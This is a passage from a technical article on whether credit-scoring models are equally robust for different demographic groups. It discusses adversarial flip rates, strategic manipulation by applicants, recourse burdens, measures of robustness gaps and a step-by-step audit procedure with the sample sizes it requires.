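The cut-off is the most direct of these choices. Using the average scores that Bakker and colleagues report, a cut-off of 620 is almost exactly at the Black average and 99 points below the white average. A cut-off of 720 is at the white average and 99 points above the Black average. These are population averages, and actual applicants will differ, but they show that the choice of cut-off can put either group nearer the boundary with the same data.

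Moving the cut-off is still not a sensible way to close a robustness gap. In the two-group example, raising it from 0 to 1.0 reverses the gap in upward flip rates among all applicants, from 5% in A and 9% in B to 10% in A and 8% in B. But it also cuts group B's approval rate from 62% to 24%, and B's approvals remain more fragile, with 29% of them within the budget compared with 20% of A's. The lender owes an explanation for a gap that it could have reduced at modest cost, by using another model or more information, without refusing more people.

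### Separating the scores from the boundary

An auditor can compare people with the same score to tell how much of a gap comes from the distribution of scores and how much from the shape of the boundary. Under a linear model, people with the same score have the same margin, so if the budget is also the same for everyone, any robustness gap must come from the distribution of scores.

Under a non-linear model, applicants with the same score can differ in how large a change in their data would reverse the decision. Suppose the score rises by 1 for each standard deviation of income among low earners, but by only 0.2 among high earners. Two approved applicants, one from each income range, both score 0.1 above the cut-off. A drop of 0.1 standard deviations in recorded income would reverse the low earner's approval, but it would take a drop of 0.5 to reverse the high earner's. If one group has more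 low earners near the cut-off, its approvals will be easier to reverse even where the scores match.

The auditor can therefore divide approved applicants into bands by score, run the same attack on everyone, and record each group's flip rate in each band. A method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955, which Blattner and Nelson adapted for their gap in AUC, then splits the total into two parts. Write q for the share of a group in a band and f for its flip rate there, and let a bar mean the average of the two groups. Then

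gap = Σ (q_B − q_A) × f̄ + Σ q̄ × (f_B − f_A),

where the sums run over the bands. The first sum is the part due to the distribution of scores, and the second is the part due to the shape of the boundary. Here is an invented case with two bands.

| Approved applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share close to the cut-off | 20% | 40% |
| Flip rate close to the cut-off | 50% | 60% |
| Flip rate farther away | 5% | 5% |
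| Overall flip rate | 14% | 27% |

The gap is 13 percentage points. The difference in scores contributes 0.2 × 55 − 0.2 × 5 = 10 points, and the shape of the boundary contributes 0.3 × 10 = 3 points.

Two bands are too few for a real audit. Within the closer band, group B's members might sit nearer the cut-off than group A's, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the effect to the boundary. Narrow bands solve the problem but need many applicants from both groups near the cut-off, far more than the 200 in the German Credit test set. The attack also has to work equally well on both groups, which may not hold for boosted trees because approximate searches can overstate the margin.

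The lender's choice of features affects the distribution of scores, and a boundary may be steep in one region because the lender had few past borrowers there to learn from, so the split doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the data and how much to the lender. A further check is to train a linear model on the same records and attack the same applicants with the same budget. If the gap shrinks and accuracy barely falls, the lender had a better option with the data it had.

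## The view that direction and cost matter more than distance

A small margin is a weakness for an approved applicant, but for a refused applicant it means that approval is close. The two views described so far count it as a weakness in both cases, whatever its cause. In the two-group example above, group A's refusals were more fragile than group B's (33% against 24%), but a refused applicant would still rather be in group A, because approval takes less effort there.

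In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) use refused applicants' distance from the decision boundary to measure how hard it is for them to obtain approval. Nanda and colleagues use the same distance to measure robustness. If one group's refused members lie farther from the boundary, that group is more robust by Nanda and colleagues' measure but worse off by Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues'. Equal distances would satisfy both. But a lender that moves the boundary away from refused applicants to make its refusals more stable also makes approval harder for them to obtain.

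On this third view, who is better placed depends on the direction in which the decision would change and what the change would cost the applicant, and a margin measures neither. The argument draws on research about applicants who respond to a lender's rule and about what refused applicants can do to obtain approval.

### How applicants and lenders respond to each other

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who can change their data once they know the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game. The decision-maker, such as a lender, publishes a rule. Each applicant then decides whether to change any features, at a cost that depends on the original and new values. Applicants make a change only if approval is worth more to them than the change costs, and they change only enough to reach the cut-off, because a higher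 score brings no further benefit. The lender wants to approve the people whose original features merited approval, so it anticipates these changes and sets a stricter rule than it would if nobody changed anything.

The paper's opening example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates with success at school. Parents who learn of this can buy books that nobody will read, and the number of books then predicts success much less well.

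Lenders often keep their scoring rules secret for this reason. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues doubt that secrecy works for long, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Ustun, Spangher and Liu mention a crowdsourced effort to reconstruct Germany's Schufa credit score in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018). *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) extends the game to applicants who must estimate an unpublished rule from whatever data they can find.

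A lender can also respond by using less data. *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (Rajan and Xiong, 2024) models a credit market in which more data lets the lender offer better terms to borrowers who look safe, which gives risky borrowers more reason to fake looking safe. If borrowers can see how much data the lender uses, it may earn more by using less. Otherwise, it can't credibly promise to limit itself, and it collects as much data as possible.

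### When changing a score costs one group more

If everyone faces the same costs, in a fairly simple form, the lender can anticipate the response and lose little accuracy. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) examines what happens when costs differ between groups and the lender must apply one rule to both. It assumes that any given change costs members of group B at least as much as members of group A. The cost may be money, time or access to information, and the same expense also weighs more on someone who has less.

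Suppose credit scores run from 0 to 100, and applicants with a true score of 50 or more would repay a loan while those below 50 would default. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, spread evenly over the scale, and a loan is worth $2,000 to each applicant. Raising a score by one point without becoming more likely to repay costs $100 in group A and $200 in group B. Members of group A will therefore add up to 20 points to reach the cut-off, and members of group B up to 10.

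Hu and colleagues give a formula for the cut-off that would judge one group perfectly:

σ = c⁻¹(c(τ) + 1),

where τ is the true threshold, c(x) is the cost of reaching a score of x from zero, c⁻¹ converts a cost back into a score, and 1 stands for the value of approval. In this case the formula gives 70 for group A and 60 for group B. No single cut-off can be both.

| Cut-off | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
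| Group A: would default, but approved | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Group A: would repay, but refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B: would default, but approved | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B: would repay, but refused | 0 | 0 | 100 |

At a cut-off of 70, the lender refuses 100 good borrowers in group B with true scores between 50 and 60. They don't raise their scores because reaching 70 would cost them more than the loan is worth. Members of group A with the same true scores pay for the extra points and get their loans. Another 100 good borrowers in group B, with true scores between 60 and 70, get loans but spend an average of $1,000 each to reach a score they would not have needed if nobody had gamed the rule.

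The lender makes 100 mistakes with a cut-off of 60 and 100 with a cut-off of 70, so if it only counts mistakes it has no reason to prefer either. If it loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan, it chooses 70. Hu and colleagues prove that the direction of the mistakes doesn't depend on these numbers. Under their assumptions, any cut-off that a rational lender would choose can wrongly approve only members of group A and wrongly refuse only members of group B. They extend the result to many features if costs are linear.

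With many features, the cheapest change also differs from the shortest one. For the applicant in the first section who scored −0.34, the shortest route to approval raised her income and lowered her debt together. If costs are linear, the cheapest route changes only the feature that moves her score most per dollar. Suppose changing recorded income costs $1,000 per standard deviation and changing recorded debt costs $500. She could reach approval by changing income alone by 0.425 standard deviations, for $425. Changing debt alone would take a longer move of 0.567 standard deviations but cost only $283, so she would change her debt.

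A standard robustness test would miss the inequality in the numerical case. The two groups have identical scores before anyone responds, so a test with the same budget for everyone shows no robustness gap at any cut-off. A test on the files the lender eventually receives would be more misleading. In those files, 200 members of group A and 100 members of group B have raised their scores to exactly the cut-off of 70. An error of 5 points could reverse 250 of group A's 500 approvals (50%) and 150 of group B's 400 (38%). Group A would look more vulnerable, although its members get credit more cheaply and none of its good borrowers has lost a loan because of the higher cut-off.

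Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing group B's costs can backfire. In one of their examples, the lender pays about 44% of those costs and raises its cut-off from 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the subsidy, it judged everyone in group B correctly but approved some unqualified members of group A. Afterwards, it judges everyone in group A correctly but refuses some qualified members of group B. Group B's successful applicants spend more than before, even with the subsidy, and only the lender gains. Subsidies do not always have this effect, and a lender can avoid it by keeping its old cut-off while paying the subsidy. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) lists later attempts to help disadvantaged groups by other means, such as designing the decision rule to reduce their costs.

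### What a stricter rule costs good borrowers

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure the harm to people who deserve approval by a rule's social burden. This is the average amount that people who would repay must spend to be sure of approval, whether or not they spend it. The social gap is the difference in this burden between two groups. In the numerical case, raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 increases the burden from $100 to $400 per good borrower in group A and from $200 to $800 in group B, so the gap grows from $100 to $400.

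Milli and colleagues prove that the burden on good borrowers never falls as the cut-off rises, and that any gain in accuracy over a rule that ignores gaming increases that burden. Even if two groups face the same costs, the gap between them can widen if good borrowers in one group start with lower scores, because more of them have to raise their scores to reach a higher cut-off.

They illustrate this with a case study of 301,536 credit scores of Black and white borrowers. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the cut-off widened the gap between the two groups in the cost of reaching it. The scores are real, but the cost of raising a score is assumed, so the case study supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size in dollars.

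These results suggest that robustness is not always good for applicants. A lender that raises its cut-off to resist gaming makes its decisions more robust in one sense, but the higher cut-off hurts the good borrowers in group B. Milli and colleagues recommend considering cut-offs between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate once people respond. The right compromise depends on how much false approvals cost and who bears the burden.

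*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) applies a similar argument to individuals. It concludes that any fixed cut-off violates individual fairness, because two people with nearly the same qualifications can face different costs if one falls just below it. This applies to every lender that uses such a cut-off, so it can't by itself identify the unfair ones. A difference in burden between groups is more useful because it depends on the lender's choice of cut-off and model.

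### What a refused applicant can do

Research on recourse begins with one refused applicant and a fixed model. Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to change the model's decision by altering actionable features, such as income. They treat other features as immutable, such as age, or as able to change in only one direction, such as having a doctorate. They then solve the problem

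minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x),

where x is the application, a is a change to it, f is the model's decision and A(x) is the set of changes open to that person. If no change in A(x) leads to approval, the person has no recourse. An attack solves almost the same problem, but typically with a distance in place of the cost and without the restriction to changes that a person could make.

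One cost measure converts each feature into its percentile among all applicants and defines the cost of a change as the largest shift it requires in any one feature. A cost of 0.25 means the applicant must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles. This avoids comparing a dollar of income with a month of credit history, but it treats a shift of 25 percentiles as equally hard in every feature unless an expert adjusts the measure.

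Two refused applicants can be equally close to the decision boundary when only one of them has any recourse. Suppose a scorecard awards one point for each of five conditions and requires all five, and both applicants have four points. One lacks a savings account and can open one tomorrow. The other defaulted eight years ago and can never meet the remaining condition, which is never having defaulted. Ustun and colleagues found this problem in a model of credit card default, where a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted left some people without recourse. They suggest replacing it with a feature that records only recent defaults. In the same experiment, changing one training setting had little effect on the error rate but nearly doubled the median cost of recourse, from 20 percentiles to 39.

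The recourse burden on a group is the average cost of recourse for its refused members. Gupta and colleagues use a simplified version, which gives every feature the same cost and ignores limits on what people can change. For a linear model, this version equals the average margin of refused applicants, so it is easy to compute, but it leaves out much of what they say makes recourse valuable. In their example, a lender refuses two business owners from different demographic groups and gives only one of them useful advice, which is to take an inexpensive course in money management. It advises the other to double her net worth.

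They argue for equal burdens on the basis of agency, people's ability to change their circumstances. A lender that gives one group a practical route to approval and another group only a theoretical one can discriminate while claiming that everyone has recourse. They also reject the complaint that equal recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged groups, because it depends on the existing standard being right.

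A group average can still mislead, because it depends on whom the lender refuses. If a group has two refused members, 1 point and 9 points below the cut-off, their average distance is 5. If the lender approves the nearer one, the average rises to 9, although nobody is worse off. A lender that approves more people from a disadvantaged group can therefore appear to increase the recourse burden on that group. Cavus and Yardimci (2026) found in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* that measured gaps on credit data also depend on how researchers search for the change that would get an applicant approved.

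### Improving one's finances and misstating them

An applicant can raise the income on her file from $50,000 to $60,000 by taking a better job or by entering a false number. Only the better job makes her more likely to repay, but both changes are identical in feature space, so the model gives her the same score either way. An adversarial attack that adds $10,000 to her income represents both changes.

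Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference by its effects. A response is gaming if it changes the prediction but not the true outcome, and improvement if it changes both for the better. For a whole population, the improvement that a rule encourages is

I(f) = average outcome after people respond − average outcome before.

To estimate I(f), a lender has to know which features cause repayment and which are only correlated with it. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is as hard as discovering those causal relationships. Records of past loans can show that people with more savings repay more often without showing that a person who adds to her savings becomes more likely to repay.

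Gaming in this sense need not involve lying. Milli and colleagues note that even creditworthy people open credit lines just to raise their scores. Their files are accurate, but they may be no better able to repay. Advice on recourse can also suggest changes that don't improve an applicant's ability to repay. One set of changes that Ustun and colleagues generated from the German Credit data would have a refused applicant borrow less, repay sooner and get a telephone. Borrowing less and repaying sooner plausibly make the loan easier to repay, but getting a telephone probably doesn't.

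Gaming is also not always wrong. Miller and colleagues cite the argument that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling decisions about themselves, whether or not their response counts as improvement. In the numerical example with a cut-off of 70, the rule is strict because other people game it, so a good borrower with a true score of 65 can get a loan only by gaming it too.

Most work on strategic classification still concerns manipulation, according to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), and this limits how widely that work's conclusions apply. If the extra points in the numerical case reflected real gains in the ability to repay, a high cut-off would be easier to defend, because some applicants would become better borrowers to meet it. Hu and colleagues answer that unequal access would still be a problem, and possibly a worse one. The group that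 can improve more easily would gain a lead that looked like merit.

### Who gains and who loses

A flip rate can combine changes with very different consequences. An upward flip may lead to an approval that ends in default, but such approvals can also occur without any perturbation.

| Case | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Downward flip by error or by a third party | Usually nobody, unless the third party wanted the refusal | An applicant who would have repaid loses the loan, and the lender loses the interest |
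| Upward flip by misstatement | The applicant, if she can repay; in that case the lender earns interest too | The lender, if she defaults; honest applicants, if the lender responds with a stricter cut-off, especially those with higher costs |
| Upward flip by real improvement | The applicant and the lender | Nobody directly, though the applicant bears the cost and people who can't afford to improve fall behind |
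| Approval that ends in default | The borrower has the money for a time | The lender loses part of the loan, and the borrower is left with debt and a worse credit record |

The last case is why being easy to approve isn't always an advantage. Ustun and colleagues warn that telling a refused applicant how to obtain approval can harm her if the suggested change doesn't improve her ability to repay. Milli and colleagues similarly exclude people who would default from their measure of social burden, because it is unclear whether easier approval would benefit them.

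### The reply from accidental instability

Unlike recourse, a clerk's typing error isn't something an applicant chooses. Nanda and colleagues include random noise as well as deliberate attacks in their definition, and they describe lower robustness as a worse quality of service. On this account, a system that makes less dependable decisions for one group serves that group less well, whichever way a particular decision changes.

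Their definition is also a partial answer to the claim that refused applicants benefit from small margins. It covers only correct decisions, so the refused applicants it counts are people who would default. If an error turns such an applicant's refusal into an approval, she ends up in the last row of the table, and the small margin has not benefited her.

This answer is weaker in lending than it first appears. If a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and estimates those chances accurately, nearly nine in ten applicants just below the cut-off would repay. Refusing them may make sense for the lender on average, but most of these refusals are mistakes because the applicant would have repaid. The definition leaves out these wrongly refused applicants, who would gain most from an upward flip. The recourse view therefore usually better describes who is well placed among refused applicants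 near a strict cut-off.

The reply is much stronger for approved applicants. An accidental approval for one person doesn't compensate another for an accidental refusal. If errors cause ten flips in each direction within a group, its approval rate stays the same, but ten people lose loans they would otherwise have had. The recourse view gives no reason to dismiss that harm, since those ten people did nothing to cause it and may not know what to correct.

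The two positions therefore conflict mainly over refusals, and a lender can ease the conflict without moving the boundary. Checking stated incomes against payslips or bank records catches some clerical errors and makes misstatement harder, while a real rise in income still counts in full. In Rajan and Xiong's model, measures against fraud can benefit borrowers as a whole, because safer borrowers may gain more than riskier ones lose. Income checks would not help people who find it harder to earn more in the first place.

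## How to measure a difference in robustness between groups

An auditor can use several measures to find which of two groups has the more fragile decisions, but they don't always give the same answer. Most start from the margin, written d(x) for an application x, but summarise it differently.

### Measures built on the margin

The simplest measure is the mean margin. For a group g with n members, it is

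M_g = (1/n) × Σ d(x).

Nanda and colleagues instead count the people who are safe. Let S_g(τ) be the share of a group's correctly classified members whose margin is larger than τ. Their measure compares a group P with everyone else:

RB(P, τ) = |S_P(τ) − S_rest(τ)|.

The two measures can rank the same groups in opposite order. Suppose each group has five approved borrowers, all of whom repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
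|---|---|---|
| Margins | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.4, 1.9 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Mean margin | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Within a budget of 0.3 | 40% | 0% |
| Within a budget of 0.65 | 40% | 60% |

Group A has the larger mean margin, but a change of 0.3 could reverse two of its five approvals and none of group B's. When the budget, the largest change allowed, rises from 0.3 to 0.65, group B becomes more fragile than group A. Robustness bias (RB) falls from 40 percentage points to 20, but because it is an absolute value, it doesn't show that the more fragile group has changed. An auditor should report the signed difference at more than one budget.

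Nanda and colleagues also have a measure that avoids choosing a budget. Let Î_P(τ) be the share of all members of P whom the model classifies correctly and whose margin is larger than τ. They plot this share against τ, take the area under the curve, and compute

σ(P) = (area for P − area for the others) / area for the others.

A negative value means that P is less robust. Each correctly classified person is counted in the curve until τ reaches that person's margin, so the area equals the group's accuracy multiplied by the mean margin of its correctly classified members. In the example, σ(A) is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.6 = +0.5. Like the mean margin, this value indicates that group A is more robust, but it doesn't show that two borrowers in the group could lose their loans after a change of 0.3.

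σ also depends on accuracy. If two groups have identical margins but the model classifies 70% of one group correctly and 90% of the other, σ is −0.22 for the first group, while RB is zero. With more than two groups, the printed formula sums the other groups' curves, so five equally robust groups would each get −0.75. An auditor should average those curves instead.

### Flip rates and approval rates

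None of these measures separates losing a loan from gaining one, which flip rates do:

D_g(ε) = approved members of g whom a change within ε can turn into refusals / all approved members of g

U_g(ε) = refused members of g whom a change within ε can turn into approvals / all refused members of g.

The robustness gap is then D_B − D_A for downward flips and U_B − U_A for upward flips. An auditor should report the two separately.

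Another approach is to measure the demographic parity difference or the equal opportunity difference before and after an attack. This captures only the net effect. If a_g is the approval rate, and D_g and U_g now stand for the flips that an attack actually causes, the attack changes the approval rate by

(1 − a_g) × U_g − a_g × D_g.

Suppose the model approves half of each group, and an attack reverses a fifth of the approvals and a fifth of the refusals in group A but no decisions in group B. Neither approval rate changes, so the demographic parity difference stays the same, even though the flip rate is 20% in group A and zero in group B.

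The result also depends on whether the attack raises or lowers each group's scores. In the earlier example of two groups with bell-shaped scores, the approval rates differ by 22 percentage points. An attack with the same budget changes that difference to 19 points if it raises every score, 25 if it lowers every score, and 37 if it raises group A's scores and lowers group B's. An ordinary accuracy attack instead raises or lowers each score according to the true outcome. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) sorts people into eight subgroups by demographic group, outcome and prediction. Accuracy attacks and fairness attacks push in the same direction in only four of them. The parity difference under an accuracy attack is therefore not the largest that the budget allows.

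The two parity measures can also move in opposite directions. When Rivas and Frank attacked their small neural network, the demographic parity difference between men and women rose, but the equal opportunity difference fell from 8.0 points to 6.4. The fall may be due to chance, since the equal opportunity figures had a standard deviation of about 5 points across the three training runs.

Published formulas often omit the direction of the difference between groups. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) defines both parity measures as absolute values. If an attack turns a 5-point lead for one group into a 5-point lead for the other, the absolute difference is 5 before and after, so it doesn't show the 10-point swing. Cavus and Yardimci measure how far refused applicants are from approval, and they set the gap to zero whenever the group they class as privileged is farther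 away. A zero in their results can therefore mean either that the groups are equal or that the privileged group is farther from approval.

### Upper and lower bounds on the margin

If no formula gives the margin, the size of the change that DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner finds is an upper bound on it. Carlini-Wagner minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to flip the decision.

An auditor can also estimate a margin by running FGSM or PGD repeatedly with different budgets. Scholten (2026), in *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, did this by binary search. The search begins with an interval from 0 to 4 and runs the attack with the midpoint as the budget. If the decision flips, the search keeps the lower half, and otherwise the upper half. It stops when the interval is narrower than 0.001. The result is only an upper bound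 on the margin, because the attack may miss a flip at a budget it tests.

Randomised smoothing replaces the trained model with an averaged version and gives a lower bound on that version's margin, as Nanda and colleagues point out. Unless the lender also uses the averaged model to make its decisions, the true margin of the lender's model need not lie between a smoothing bound and an attack bound.

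Tree ensembles are better suited to this. The exact search that Kantchelian and colleagues developed works on the lender's own model. If an auditor stops the software early, it can still return two numbers for each applicant: the size of the smallest change found so far that flips the decision, and a distance within which it has proved that no such change exists.

An auditor who has both a lower bound from attacks and an upper bound from proofs can see how much of a measured gap is certain. Suppose attacks flip 10% of approvals in group A and 18% in group B, and proofs rule out a flip for 80% of approvals in group A and 73% in group B. The true flip rate is then between 10% and 20% for group A and between 18% and 27% for group B. The gap measured by attacks is 8 percentage points, but the true gap (B minus A) could be anywhere from −2 to 17 points, so the auditor can't tell which group is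 more vulnerable.

Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, object to relying on the margin. They found that CIFAR-10 images at similar distances from the boundary needed different numbers of attack steps, and they count an image as more robust if it needs more. The number of steps is irrelevant to a clerk's error, because the clerk isn't searching for a way to change the decision. It matters more if someone probes a lender's model with trial applications. An auditor worried about that could record how many trials it took to flip each decision.

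### When an attack works better on one group

Suppose a change within the budget could reverse 16% of approvals in group A and 20% in group B. An attack finds 95% of the possible reversals in group A but only 60% of those in group B. The auditor then measures 15% for group A and 12% for group B, and wrongly concludes that group B is more robust.

A study by Cavus and Yardimci suggests that this problem occurs in credit data. They compared three ways of finding the smallest change that would get a refused applicant approved, using four credit datasets and the Adult income data. The What-If method returns the most similar application in the data that the model approves. If the data contain few people like the applicant, that application may be far away even though a small change would be enough. What-If produced larger gaps against disadvantaged groups, while an evolutionary search that can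 construct new applications produced almost none. Both methods were run on the same models, so the What-If search must have caused much of its gap. Because their measure cannot go below zero, the near-zero result does not prove that the groups were equal.

When a model uses tabular data, a weak attack can miss most of the cases in which a small change to the inputs would flip the prediction. Scholten tested TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on artificial tables, on 142 cases from a breast cancer dataset. With a budget of 0.25 standard deviations per feature, PGD run directly on TabPFN fooled it in 12 cases. Changes computed to fool a logistic regression fooled it in 37, and changes computed for another linear model fooled it in 45. TabPFN got only three of the unaltered cases wrong, so the direct attack had missed most of the cases that could be flipped. The study didn't compare demographic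 groups, but if direct attacks on a credit model miss more of these cases in one part of the data than in another, groups concentrated in that part will look safer than they are.

Some checks are easy to run. An auditor can try several attacks, including changes found by attacking a simpler model, and count an applicant as flipped if any of them succeeds. The true flip rate can't fall as the budget grows, so if the measured rate falls, as PGD's did on one of Scholten's artificial datasets, the attack is missing flips. Restarting from more random points may then help more than adding steps, as it did for TabPFN.

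Agreement between two similar attacks is weaker evidence. On Nanda and colleagues' image networks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner agreed with each other about the direction of the gap in 94% of comparisons (708 of 755), but each agreed with exact calculations only 83% of the time.

### Choices that change the answer

Nanda and colleagues count only correct decisions, but a lender can tell whether a decision was correct only for approved borrowers whose loans have ended. An audit of recent applications therefore has to count all applicants, whether approved or refused. Once the loans end, the auditor can repeat the downward test on borrowers who repaid, since they had the strongest claim to their loans.

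The auditor must also decide which features the attack may change. Rivas and Frank's attack could change a sampling weight, which the census uses to scale up its survey and which is not a fact about the person. It could also change years of education but not the separate field for level of education, so it could give someone more schooling without a higher qualification. Niewzwaag and colleagues let their gradient attacks change four features of Lending Club loans: income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as cards, and the share of that credit in use. Since the ratio depends on income, changing the two independently can produce an application with inconsistent figures. A more realistic test changes the income and recalculates the ratio.

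Scaling matters just as much. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and used a budget of 0.1, a tenth of the feature's range. The highest income in their raw data was about $8.7 million, which would give a budget of about $870,000. But they filtered out implausible values before rescaling, so the actual budget depends on the highest income they kept. If that were $250,000, the budget would be $25,000.

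Standard deviations are less sensitive to a few extreme values, but they don't make effort equal either. In the same data, 0.3 standard deviations of income is about $18,500, which is 21% of a $90,000 income and 41% of a $45,000 income. A fixed sum therefore allows members of a lower-earning group a larger proportional change. A fixed sum suits a test of rounding errors, which don't depend on income, but not a test of applicants who each overstate their income by 10%.

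*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) proposes setting budgets by what a change costs, for example in money. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, give an exact formula for logistic regression. With two features whose costs per standard deviation are k₁ and k₂, it becomes

effort = distance of the score from the cut-off / √(w₁²/k₁² + w₂²/k₂²).

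The applicant from the first section has a score of −0.34 under a model with weights of 0.8 on income and −0.6 on debt. If changing income is twice as hard as changing debt, so that k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, her effort is 0.34/0.72 = 0.47. If both were equally hard, with k₁ = k₂ = 1, her effort would be 0.34, the same as her ordinary margin.

In a linear model, the denominator is the same for every applicant, so if group B's average effort is 1.5 times group A's under one set of costs, it is also 1.5 times group A's under any other. The costs affect this ratio only if they differ between groups or if some applicants run into limits on what they can change. In a non-linear model, the choice of costs can affect the comparison even without such differences or limits.

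Finally, an attack might not use its full budget. When Rivas and Frank trained their models on perturbed records, the nominal budget was 0.3, but the attack took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so no feature could move by more than 0.10, as they acknowledge. Their final test used steps of 0.06 and could reach the full 0.3. An auditor can check for a shortfall by multiplying the number of steps by their size and by measuring how far the changed applications moved. DeepFool's results are comparable with PGD's only if the auditor discards every flip that needed a change larger than PGD's budget.

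### How many applicants a test needs

Suppose a change within the budget can reverse 8% of approvals in group A and 16% in group B. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the groups are really equal. Writing p_A and p_B for the two flip rates and p̄ for their average, the number of applicants needed from each group is

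n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))]² / (p_B − p_A)².

Here p̄ is 0.12, and the formula gives (0.901 + 0.383)² / 0.0064, or 258 approved applicants in each group. A common correction for small samples raises this to 283. To detect a smaller gap, such as 12% versus 8%, the auditor needs 882 approved applicants in each group before that correction.

Upward flips can be harder to test because refusals may be rare. To tell upward flip rates of 33% and 24% apart, an auditor needs 394 refused applicants in each group. If a lender refuses only 16% of one group, the auditor needs about 2,500 applications from that group to get 394 refusals.

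Many published comparisons use small samples. Cavus and Yardimci used at most 50 refused applicants from each group, and on German Credit they had only 14 in one group and 22 in the other. Even with 50 in each group, a test of flip rates would have 80% power only if the gap were as wide as 8% versus 30%, so a study of this size that finds no gap may have been unable to detect one.

Sampling more people from the majority group helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited data on group A, the auditor would need about 165 approved applicants from group B. With 258 from each group and measured rates of 8% and 16%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 14 percentage points, so the audit would show that a gap exists but leave its size uncertain.

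### An audit, step by step

A lender could carry out the following audit with its own model and records.

1. Before looking at any results, write down the disturbance to test, its direction, the groups and one main budget. An example is "downward flips when recorded income and debt are each wrong by up to 5%". An auditor who tests four groups, three budgets and both directions runs 24 tests, and at the 5% level about one of them will look significant by chance.

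2. Draw a random sample of recent applications from each group, large enough for the rarer decision. Count separately the applicants whom the model could not score.

3. Reproduce the whole decision, including fixed rules. If the lender refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, a higher score won't get those applicants approved, and a test on the score alone will report upward flips that can't happen.

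4. List the features that the disturbance can affect, set realistic limits for each, and recalculate any feature that depends on another.

5. Attack every sampled application toward the opposite decision at half the main budget, at the main budget and at twice that. Use the exact formula for a linear model and several attacks for a neural network. For a tree ensemble, use exact search if possible. At the 375 seconds per case that it took on images of digits, 516 applicants would take a little over two days on one computer.

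6. Repeat the test with random errors of the same size, to see whether the gap also appears under ordinary mistakes.

7. Report D and U for each group, with the signed gaps and their confidence intervals, and split each gap by score band, as described earlier.

8. Run the same test on a linear model, as suggested earlier, and on any other model that the lender considered. Ask the lender to explain why it passed over any that had a smaller gap and similar accuracy.

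A regulator may not have access to the model's internal weights. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the model's decisions, and tests it on five datasets, including credit card applications. The attack succeeded in more than 95% of cases on every dataset. Such a high rate is a drawback in an audit because it leaves little room for success rates to differ between groups, so the regulator would need a smaller attack budget.

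A lender might also answer test queries differently from real applications. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) presents a method for estimating differences between groups in the rate of favourable predictions when an adversary falsifies some of the answers to queries. On a linear model of the COMPAS criminal records, heavy falsification raised the method's error only from 0.019 to 0.021. The method does not measure flip rates, so a regulator who tests robustness would still have to check a sample of the answers against the lender's actual decisions.

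Step 2 assumes that the auditor knows each applicant's group. If the lender has no record of race, the auditor can estimate it. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, for example, combines an applicant's surname and address to give a probability for each racial group. Mistakes in these estimates usually shrink the measured gap. Suppose the true flip rates are 8% in group A and 16% in group B. Of the people whom the method assigns to group B, 80% really belong to it, and of those it assigns to group A, 90% do. The measured rates are then

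assigned to B: 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 8% = 14.4%

assigned to A: 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 16% = 8.8%.

The gap shrinks from 8 points to 5.6, and the auditor needs about 513 approved applicants in each group instead of 258. An auditor who knows the two accuracy rates can recover the original 8 points by dividing the measured gap by 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7.

That correction works only if, within each true group, decisions about the people the method misclassifies are as easy to flip as decisions about everyone else. This may not hold, because the method relies on addresses, and members of group B who live in mostly group A neighbourhoods may have different incomes and credit files from other members of group B. Fang and colleagues cite Zhang's (2018) finding that the choice of method can substantially change estimates of racial disparities in mortgage pricing. They also cite Kallus and colleagues (2022), who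 calculate the full range of disparities consistent with the data when the protected attribute appears only in a separate dataset. An auditor who has to infer race should report a range of this kind. If the range includes zero, the auditor cannot conclude which group is more fragile.

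## How much an applicant can change in practice

If small changes to an application reversed hardly any lending decisions, any gap in vulnerability between groups would be small. How many decisions they reverse depends on which fields can differ from the truth, and by how much. Borrowers write their own loan descriptions and usually state their own income, but a credit bureau supplies their payment history. Attacks test how a model responds when some of these fields change, but studies of real loan files are needed to show what people misstate.

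### Four attacks on Lending Club loans

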